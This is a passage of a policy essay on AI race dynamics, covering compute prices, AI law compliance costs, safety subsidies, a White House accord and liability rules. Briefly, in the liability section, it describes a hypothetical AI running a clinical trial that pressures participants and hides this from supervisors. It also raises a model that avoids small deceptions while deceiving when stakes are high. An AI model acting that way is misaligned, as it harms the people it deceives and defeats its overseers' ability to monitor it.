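A and B measure how productive the firm is. Performance rises by β percent when the firm uses 1 percent more computing power on it, and α is the corresponding percentage for safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 2, a 1 percent rise in performance lowers s by about 2 percent unless the firm does more safety work.

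A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its safety level gives the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. In the main version, any firm can cause a disaster, and the industry is safe only if every firm avoids one. Let σ be the probability of that and q the firm's chance of winning. With a prize of 1 and a price of c for computing power, the firm maximises

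σq − (1 − σ)d − c(S + P),

where d is the cost that a disaster imposes on the firm. Each firm counts its own d and ignores what the others lose.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the firms are identical, dearer computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. The reason is easiest to see by putting the first equation into the second:

s = (A/B^θ) × S^α / P^(θβ).

Using 1 percent more computing power for safety raises s by about α percent, and using 1 percent more for performance lowers it by about θβ percent. If a firm increases both by 1 percent, s rises when α is larger than θβ and falls when it is smaller. A higher price for computing power makes firms cut back on both, which reverses these effects. The higher price therefore raises s when α is smaller than θβ, meaning that capability creates danger faster than the accompanying safety work removes it.

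Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. Two firms each start with s = 4, and a higher price for computing power makes both halve the amount they use for performance and for safety.

| θ | Each firm's s after the cut | Each firm avoids disaster | Both firms avoid disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 77% | 59% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 85% | 72% |

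The same price increase lowers the industry's chance of avoiding disaster by 5 percentage points in the first row and raises it by 8 in the last. In the full model, the firms also change how they divide their computing power, which would change the sizes of these effects but not their directions.

The same condition applies when computing power gets cheaper. If θ is above α/β, better chips make a disaster more likely even though no firm has become greedier. But θ can be low or negative if customers buy only safe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. In that case, a tax on computing power would reduce safety.

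It is hard to say which case describes advanced AI. There is good evidence that performance follows a formula like the one in the model. Jensen and colleagues found much less research on how safety improves with computing power, though some safety tests show a similar pattern. Those tests cover the behaviour of existing language models, so they may be a poor guide to catastrophic failures of later ones. If α and β are roughly equal, a tax helps only when each 1 percent of extra performance reduces the odds of safety by more than 1 percent.

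The model has other limits. Its equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues calculated equilibria for many sets of numbers and checked that the pattern held in each. They did this for two firms, which buy only computing power and can't enter or leave the race, so the model doesn't cover a price increase large enough to drive out a competitor.

### Different prices for different firms

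Jensen and colleagues also let the price of computing power differ between firms, as it does when a cloud company offers one AI developer a discount. A very large discount for one firm makes disaster very unlikely. The favoured firm gets so far ahead that its rival can barely compete, and it can then spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A firm that gained from better performance even without a rival would have less reason to switch to safety work.

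A small discount can have the opposite effect. Unless θ is fairly low, the favoured firm uses a small discount to compete harder, so safety falls before it rises as the discount grows. In one set of calculations, one firm is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and whichever firm gets the discount pays half the usual price. When θ is moderately high, giving the discount to the more productive firm is best, because a wider lead relieves some of the pressure on it. When θ is very high, giving neither firm a discount is safest.

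Jensen and colleagues find that whether a discount should go to the more cautious firm depends on what makes that firm cautious. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, the discount should go to the firm that thinks it is harder. If instead the firms differ in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to help the less worried one, because it would sacrifice much more safety to catch up if it fell behind than a worried firm would. Differential pricing therefore looks risky as a policy, since a government would need to know a good deal about each firm to choose the right one.

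### What the new AI laws cost

All existing estimates of what the AI laws cost are far below the fixed cost that would drive out a leading developer. In the previous section's example of three firms competing for a $36 billion prize, each firm earned $4 billion before its fixed cost, so compliance would have to cost a firm more than $4 billion to drive it out.

The most detailed figures for Europe are in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which prices a draft of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament had proposed. The draft was stricter than the other versions then under discussion, and it was not the text the EU finally adopted. For a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, the cost comes to about €0.8 million:

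- €362,500 for internal evaluations, which assumes five extra staff working for three months on San Francisco salaries
- €101,162 for outside evaluators
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

That is 1.34 percent of the roughly €61 million it would take to build such a model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, compliance costs rise to about €1.4 million and the investment to about €2 billion, so the share falls to 0.07 percent. Investment grows 33-fold between the two models, while compliance costs less than double. Compliance is therefore nearly a fixed cost for each model, which burdens small developers more than large ones.

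These are rough figures from an organisation arguing for stricter rules, and they leave out the cost of delay. The Future Society assumes that internal evaluations of the largest models take more than five months. The firm in an earlier example gains $40 million by releasing a month sooner. If evaluations delayed its release by only one month, it would lose far more than the entire compliance bill. A firm could avoid much of that delay by evaluating a model while still developing it.

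Chips and other hardware make up about €1.94 billion of the €2 billion cost of the largest model. A 10 percent levy on them would cost about €194 million, more than 130 times as much as compliance with the draft law.

California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will require a yearly outside audit, which neither California nor New York does. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and report on each new model. It must also normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

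Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, opposed an earlier version of the New York bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how long compliance would take. Their estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The final law has the same revenue threshold as the Illinois law, $500 million a year, so even the higher figure is 0.11 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a smaller share for the largest companies, which earn many times as much.

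Language models are a weak source for such an estimate, and official estimates may be no better. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable." For a California rule on risk assessments, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year, while two language models estimated 400 to 580. But even if the highest New York estimate were five times too low, the cost would still be under 0.6 percent of the threshold revenue.

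The costs in the three states also overlap. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, a developer that already complies in California and New York can meet most of the Illinois requirements with modest changes. It will need no significant new spending for more than a year. The main exception is the audits that begin in 2028, whose price is uncertain because few firms know both auditing and AI safety. If an audit cost $10 million, the invented figure used earlier, it would equal 2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold.

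New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the regulator. If a state divides this cost equally among them, the charge is one more fixed cost. If it divides the cost in proportion to revenue, a more successful company pays more, and the charge works like a very small tax on the prize.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE bill, said it would ensure that no company had an economic incentive to cut corners on safety. The cost of compliance is far too small to do that, and most of it doesn't depend on how fast a company moves. If the law changes the incentive, it must do so through companies' duty to follow their own safety plans and the penalties for breaking them.

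### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

A compliance cost that is trivial for a leading company can be too much for a small one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful test because it covers companies of almost every size. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

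*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of these changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising.

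The results of both studies fit the prediction that a fixed cost removes weaker competitors and discourages new ones. Neither study isolates that effect, because the GDPR also restricts what companies may do with personal data. Some apps may have left because their business depended on data they could no longer use, and some websites may have dropped suppliers to avoid legal risk.

The American AI laws are less likely to drive companies out of the market, because their revenue thresholds spare start-ups the most expensive duties. The GDPR evidence suggests that a law without such an exemption would mainly reduce the number of challengers in the AI race and do little to change what speed costs the leaders.

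AI may itself make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes that some regulations take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, partly because large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups. This would help smaller developers stay in the market, and it would also reduce a cost that already does little to slow the largest ones.

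## Required safety work and how firms offset it

The state AI laws cost developers little, but a law could require far more safety work than developers do now. More safety work makes AI development less dangerous at any given speed. It can also lead firms to go faster, because a firm that worries less about an accident has less reason to wait.

Suppose a firm would earn $90 million from its first new model in a year, $60 million from a second, $30 million from a third and $10 million from a fourth. (All figures here are invented.) Each release has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the firm $2 billion, an expected cost of $40 million. The firm therefore releases two models, because a third would earn $10 million less than its expected accident cost.

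Suppose a rule makes the firm run a safety research programme, which costs $70 million a year however many models it releases and halves the danger of each one. The expected cost of accidents falls from $40 million to $20 million per release, so a third model becomes profitable. If the rule instead requires tests that cost $25 million per model and also halve the danger, each release costs the firm $45 million in tests and expected accidents. A third model is then even less attractive than without the rule.

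| Rule | Cost of each release, including accident risk ($m) | Releases a year | Chance of an accident in the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 40 | 2 | 4% |
| Safety research programme | 20 | 3 | 3% |
| Safety tests for each model | 45 | 2 | 2% |

The research programme lowers the risk, but the extra release cancels half of the improvement. With more extra releases, the risk could be higher than it would be without the programme. If the third, fourth and fifth models would earn $30 million, $28 million and $26 million, the firm would release all five under the programme, and the chance of an accident would rise to 5 percent.

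The tests don't speed the firm up, because a profit-maximising firm already runs any test that saves it more than the test costs. Tests that it runs only because of a rule therefore make each release more expensive overall. Required safety work is more likely to speed firms up when its cost doesn't depend on how many models they release.

### More safety research, faster racing

Safety work in Gan's model resembles the research programme because the knowledge it produces makes every later system less dangerous. Gan raises all three labs' safety share above the usual 5 percent and calculates how fast they then race.

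| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research | Catastrophe probability if labs race | Catastrophe probability if labs coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A racing lab still waits another month only if doing so reduces cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent. The safety requirement doesn't change this threshold, because it doesn't change the prize or the value of a head start. But with a 25 percent safety share, labs build up safety knowledge about 1.6 times as fast, which leaves less danger for an extra month to remove. So they speed up until an extra month would again reduce hazard by 8.3 percent, or until they are using all their computing power. In the bottom row they are using all of it, since the 75 and 25 percent shares add up to 100 percent.

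The requirement still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points. Gan's other results imply that the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent, so faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. The labs also reach the end of the dangerous period in about 16 months instead of 18.

Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of it yielded 25 percent more knowledge and the labs didn't speed up, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the three improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Some of this acceleration is reasonable, because labs that decided together would also go slightly faster once development became safer. Their research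 share would rise from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and their risk would still fall from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

Worse safety research can also speed up the race. When Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and the risk reaches 89 percent. Labs then learn too little from waiting to justify a month's delay. So whether better safety research speeds up or slows down a race depends on the starting point.

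These figures all come from a model with assumed inputs, and one assumption probably makes the offset too large. In the main scenario, 45 percent of each lab's computing power serves customers, but none does when the safety share is 25 percent. The labs give up their customers because revenue earned along the way has no value in the model. A real developer needs that revenue, so it would probably take some of the computing power for safety from capability research, which would slow it down.

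### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that is not legally enforceable. Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

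The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
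2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

The companies will also meet to set common standards. The text leaves legislation for later ("it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations"). It contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

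Gan thinks the accord will not slow the race because it sets no speed limit, leaving each lab free to choose its research share. The audits could make labs do more safety work, or do it better, but based on the results above, the risk would still be 53.6 percent even if the accord led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. That increase is a generous assumption, since the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding, but Gan thinks each lab would still be free to set its own speed.

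### What audits could change

Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't include the monitoring and oversight processes themselves. Audits could affect speed in at least three ways that the model leaves out.

The first is by correcting a lab's beliefs about danger. Labs in the model know how risky their work is, but real ones may not. At a 50 percent research share, a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, but by only 1.7 percent if the risk is 25 percent. A lab that wrongly believes its risk is 25 percent sees only a fifth of the benefit of waiting. If an auditor corrected that belief, the lab would have more reason to slow down, even though the prize hadn't changed. An auditor could also reassure a lab that was too worried, which would speed it up. The accord's auditors may do neither, because their job is to check whether existing controls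 work, and they don't have to estimate how dangerous the next model will be.

Audits could also delay releases. The companies have promised to fix the problems that auditors find, but not to hold back a model until they do. If a board committee had to approve each release, the audit would become more like the tests in the earlier example, whose cost grows with the number of models.

Finally, audits could show companies what their rivals are doing. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to keep to a shared pace when they can hide their capabilities. A trustworthy report that a rival was holding back could make a company more willing to hold back too. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. It also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies might struggle to compare results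 even if they shared them.

Gan's conclusion therefore seems right for the accord as written. It is less convincing for audits in general, because a law could require auditors to assess danger, delay unsafe releases and share their findings with the developer's rivals.

### When one firm's duty reduces another's effort

The companies in the accord build general-purpose models, which other firms adapt for uses such as healthcare or legal work. A rule for either kind of firm may change how much safety work the other does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a weak rule for the adapting firm, or "specialist", can make the finished product less safe.

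In the model, the developer of a general-purpose AI system first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. A specialist firm then invests as well and sells the product, and the two firms share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

The paper's basic example can be solved by hand. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 1, which the firms split equally. Raising safety by x costs x², so the marginal cost is 2x. Without a rule, the developer gains 0.5 from each extra unit and stops at x = 0.25, where the marginal cost equals that gain. The specialist makes the same calculation and adds another 0.25, bringing the total to 0.5.

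Now suppose the finished product must have a safety level of at least 0.4, and only the specialist is responsible for meeting this standard. The product already exceeds it, but the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer does no safety work. If the developer keeps investing 0.25, it earns half of 0.5, or 0.25, minus a cost of 0.0625, which leaves about 0.19. If it invests nothing, it earns half of 0.4, or 0.20, and has no cost. The developer therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

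| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's earnings from safety | Specialist's earnings from safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

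With these numbers, the rule backfires if the standard is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing its safety work. Above 0.5, the specialist has to make the product safer than it was without a rule. At a standard of 0.6, the specialist loses money on safety but stays in business because it still earns about 0.19 from performance.

The bottom row shows that a rule can also make both firms better off. If each promised to invest 0.5, both would earn more from safety than they do without a rule. But once the developer had invested, the specialist could raise its earnings from 0.25 to 0.31 by investing only 0.25. The developer can foresee this, so it would not rely on the specialist's promise. A rule that binds both firms makes the promise credible.

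Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule for the specialist will backfire whenever costs have this general quadratic form and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. This is true even if the firms can negotiate how to split the revenue. A rule that covers only the developer never backfires in their model, which is mildly reassuring about the laws in California, New York and Illinois, since those laws put their main duties on large developers.

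The model has one developer, so it contains no race. But it does show when required safety work reduces a developer's investment in performance. Suppose that investing p in performance and s in safety costs the developer

p² + s² + 2mps,

where m measures how much safety work raises the cost of performance. If a rule sets s, the developer chooses

p = 0.25 − ms.

If safety and performance compete for the same engineers and chips, m is positive. With m = 0.2, a safety requirement of 0.5 cuts the developer's investment in performance from 0.21 to 0.15. If m is zero, the requirement doesn't affect performance. If safety work also makes the AI more useful, m is negative and the requirement raises performance. The labs in Gan's model speed up partly because their extra safety work takes resources from serving customers, not from capability research.

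### Does the backfire survive bargaining?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model where one developer sells access to several competing firms. As in Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer does its safety work first, but it then negotiates a fee with each firm based on how much the AI model is worth to that firm. A developer that neglected safety would leave its customers with more work to do, so they would pay it less. Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to this bargaining, to competition among the customers and to a different assumption about what safety work costs.

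Suppose customers want a safety level worth 100 units of work. If the developer supplies 60, customers add the other 40. A minimum of 80 for the finished product changes nothing, because the product already exceeds it. A minimum of 120 makes customers add 60 if the developer still supplies 60. The developer may choose to supply more, but it never supplies less. Minimum standards for the developer don't reduce total safety either.

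Without regulation, the developer tends to do too little safety work because the fees it collects capture only part of that work's value. A moderate minimum standard for the developer can therefore increase the industry's total profit, as long as customers also do some safety work. If customers do none because the developer already does so much, the standard helps only if competition among customers isn't too fierce or the developer has little bargaining power. A standard that is too strict could drive the developer out of the market or lead customers to stop using AI.

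Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, not catastrophic risks. The paper is useful evidence that weak rules don't always backfire, but its model leaves out competition among developers, so it can't show whether required safety work makes rival developers race faster.

### Paying for safety work

Governments could also pay developers to do safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. They estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

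In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) compares the research credit to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research into treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the subsidy changed where they spent it, and regulators approved hundreds of these treatments in the following decades. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 to 2 percent.

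Arbel sees the fact that credits don't slow development as a political advantage. It also means that their supporters don't expect them to end the race. Whether a credit changes the pressure to hurry depends on its size and the work it covers.

The firm from the start of this section wouldn't voluntarily pay $25 million to test a model, because testing would reduce its expected accident losses by only $20 million. A credit of $10 million per model would make testing worthwhile.

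| Credit for testing each model ($m) | Does the firm test? | Cost of each release, including accident risk ($m) | Releases a year | Chance of an accident in the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | 40 | 2 | 4% |
| 10 | Yes | 35 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | Yes | 20 | 3 | 3% |

The $10 million credit gets the firm to test, which halves the risk. It also raises the gain from an extra release by $5 million, but not by enough for the firm to add one. A credit that covers the whole cost of testing also gets the firm to test, but it makes releasing so cheap that the firm adds a third release. A credit for a fixed research programme doesn't directly raise the gain from an extra release, but the firm may still speed up once the research makes its models safer.

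Another objection is that companies may claim the credit for capability research. Arbel acknowledges that many measures of safety improve as models become more capable, and suggests auditing companies' claims. He also argues that companies already invest so much in capabilities that elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would make little sense. But a company could benefit without an elaborate scheme. For example, a method that made models follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work and also help sell them. If the company would have developed it anyway, the credit would increase its profit without improving safety.

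The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. In Tsoy's model, when the developer's customers do some of the safety work, a subsidy to them raises the total amount done. A subsidy to the developer would mostly lead the customers to do less. If the customers do no safety work, the developer should get the subsidy.

Arbel's other proposals reward safe products. Customers might get a 10 percent tax credit for spending on certified AI services, and developers with good safety records might get priority for government contracts. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would also have a reason to seek certification, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to meet American energy standards.

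These rewards could reduce the gain from speed if a developer had to finish its safety work to qualify. A developer that released a model a month early would then have to sell it without certification for that month and would lose sales as a result.

But if every leading developer can qualify without slowing down, the credit makes the whole market more valuable, including the leading firm's position. In the basic contest, effort rises in proportion to the prize, so a credit that made the prize 10 percent larger would raise each firm's effort by 10 percent. A government contract for the first developer to obtain certification would have a similar effect, because it would give developers another reason to finish first.

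## Fines and liability for harm

Unlike a tax credit, which pays a developer for its safety work, liability makes a developer pay when its AI does damage. Of all the rules that change costs, liability gives the best reason to doubt that firms will race as hard as before, because hurrying makes damage more likely and so raises the amount a firm can expect to pay.

The amount a firm can expect to pay is

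expected charge = chance of harm × chance of being held liable × amount.

Suppose a firm can release a new model now or test it for three more months. A month's lead is worth $40 million, as in the first section's example, so testing would cost the firm $120 million. Suppose too that a serious accident would do $2 billion of damage and that testing would lower the chance of one from 10 to 2 percent (these figures are also invented). If the firm must pay for all the damage, its expected liability is $200 million if it releases now and $40 million if it tests. Testing saves $160 million and costs $120 million, so the firm tests.

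The firm now loses money by rushing, which contradicts the strong form of the claim. If its rivals face the same liability and also test, the firm may not fall behind.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability suits AI better than a tax on risk would. A government can tax carbon because it knows roughly how much each tonne adds to climate change, but it would find it much harder to estimate how much danger a particular decision by an AI lab adds. If an AI system does cause harm, a court can probably trace it to the firm responsible. A firm that expects to pay for harm will work out for itself how much testing is enough, so the government doesn't have to decide that in advance.

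### When the firm doesn't pay in full

The result depends on the firm paying for all the harm it causes. In the table, the firm tests only if doing so saves more than $120 million.

| Situation | Chance of being held liable | Amount the firm pays ($m) | Expected charge if it releases now ($m) | Expected charge if it tests ($m) | Saving from testing ($m) | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
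| Full liability | 100% | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 160 | Tests |
| Courts trace half of all accidents | 50% | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 | Releases now |
| The firm has only $1 billion | 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 | Releases now |
| The law caps the fine at $3 million | 100% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | Releases now |
| Nobody can collect after the catastrophe | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Releases now |

If courts trace only half of all accidents to the firm, they can restore the original incentive by doubling the damages to $4 billion, but only if the firm can pay that much. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, points out that firms that expect to escape liability and firms that can't afford to pay may both take too little care, because neither expects to bear the full cost.

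Courts will never trace some harms to the firm that set them off. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out something dangerous. OpenAI might be liable for the damage, but Meta would not be. So even strict liability law leaves out one of the main harms of racing, which is that one firm's speed makes its rivals less careful.

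The third row shows what economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

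In the AI example, liability gives a firm enough reason to test only if the firm has at least $1.5 billion. That threshold would be the same if an accident could do $200 billion of damage, because a firm with $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, however large the damage. Large AI companies could pay for many ordinary accidents in full, so limited assets weaken the incentive to test most for start-ups and for catastrophes.

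The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. If the law required three months of testing, a firm that tested would owe nothing in the 2 percent of cases where an accident still happened. Testing would then reduce its expected loss by 10 percent of its assets instead of 8, so assets of $1.2 billion would be enough to make it test. Shavell proves that, for this reason, negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does.

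A negligence rule requires courts to decide how much care is reasonable in a field where even experts don't know how to make the most capable systems safe. Weil prefers strict liability because it also rewards firms for finding new safety methods, while a negligence rule requires only established ones. A firm that meets the negligence standard also pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it may release too many models.

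### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil accepts that no court can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so he proposes charging firms for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. The firm therefore pays for the risk before a catastrophe that could bankrupt it or leave no court to order payment.

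American law makes such an award difficult. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm, which here is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but he would prefer legislation because companies need to know about the liability before they make decisions.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil replies that any safety policy depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury can learn from the failure that led to the case. This is a good answer to people who prefer detailed safety rules. Still, if the jury put the chance at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

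The firm in the example would also pay too little if dangerous systems don't always fail in a small way first. Suppose only one in ten such deployments leads to a near miss. The firm then expects to pay $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion after a near miss to make up the difference, and many firms couldn't pay that. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely.

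Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A firm could train its model not to deceive people in ways that lead to lawsuits, while the model still deceived them when more was at stake. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a defender of the proposal accepts this objection and suggests basing the damages on how closely the two risks are correlated. The award would be large if the measures that prevent the small harm would also prevent the catastrophe, and small if they wouldn't. That seems right in principle, but it gives the jury another quantity to estimate.

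### Making firms insure

Weil would also require AI developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself couldn't deploy its system. Developers would therefore start paying for the risk when they deploy a system, rather than years later after a lawsuit.

Firms with few assets won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if a person with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

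Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can see how careful their customers are, and to weaken the incentive to take care if they can't. Suppose the AI firm must insure against the full $2 billion. If the insurer can check whether the firm has tested its model, a fair premium is $40 million with testing and $200 million without, so the firm saves $160 million by testing, even if it has only $1 billion of its own. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same premium either way, so the firm gains nothing by testing and releases now. A firm with $3 billion would have tested without insurance, so here the requirement makes it less careful.

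The audits discussed in the previous section could matter more if insurance were compulsory, because insurers could base premiums on them. Compulsory insurance could also keep out firms that are safe but poor. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe costing trillions, so coverage would still need a limit.

Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024) acknowledges that developers may move to countries with weaker laws, and that governments, which are often immune from lawsuits, respond more to politics than to money. It also says that a winner-take-all race may cause problems that charging firms for risk doesn't fully solve.

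### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, first posted December 2025, revised May 2026) tries to explain why such a race might continue no matter how large the danger is. In its model, two players, which could be firms or countries, are developing AGI, and each decides when to deploy it. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower.

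AGI is worth V if it is safe, which it is with probability π. More time for safety research raises π. If the AGI is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader also pays a deployment cost of I. If the follower gets a share S of the value, the expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player that fears its rival is about to deploy compares these two payoffs. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels. The player prefers to lead if

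V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

This threshold doesn't contain D. If the leader takes everything, S is zero and the threshold is simply I/π.

Suppose π is 80 percent, I is $20 billion, D is $200 billion and S is zero. (These figures are invented.) A player would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than 20/0.8 = $25 billion. But deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π = (20 + 40)/0.8 = $75 billion.

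If AGI is worth between $25 billion and $75 billion, a player deploys even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". At $50 billion, for example, the leader expects to lose $20 billion, but the follower expects to lose $40 billion. Doubling D to $400 billion raises the upper threshold to $125 billion but leaves the lower one at $25 billion, so the greater danger widens the region without making anyone wait.

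Private liability changes this because only the leader pays it. If the leader owes K when its AGI proves unsafe, a player prefers to lead only if

V > (I + (1 − π)K)/π.

To find the right K, Tan asks when the two players would deploy if they decided together. They would count the catastrophe twice, because it costs each of them D, so they would wait until

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π = (20 + 80)/0.8 = $125 billion.

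The two conditions match when K = 2D, or $400 billion in the example.

| Private liability ($bn) | AGI value at which a player deploys ($bn) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 75 |
| 400 | 125 |

A $200 billion liability is enough to move deployment to the old upper threshold. The other $200 billion makes the leader account for its rival's loss as well. Tan counts the region as closed only when deployment is delayed until the joint threshold of $125 billion.

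Tan acknowledges that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for severe disasters that society could survive, and that amounts smaller than that would still delay deployment, as the table shows. He also expects liability to have some effect on the worst risks, because survivable and unsurvivable disasters come from the same failure to make AI safe, and a developer can't tell in advance which one it might cause. Others' worry that companies will fix only the small failures points the opposite way.

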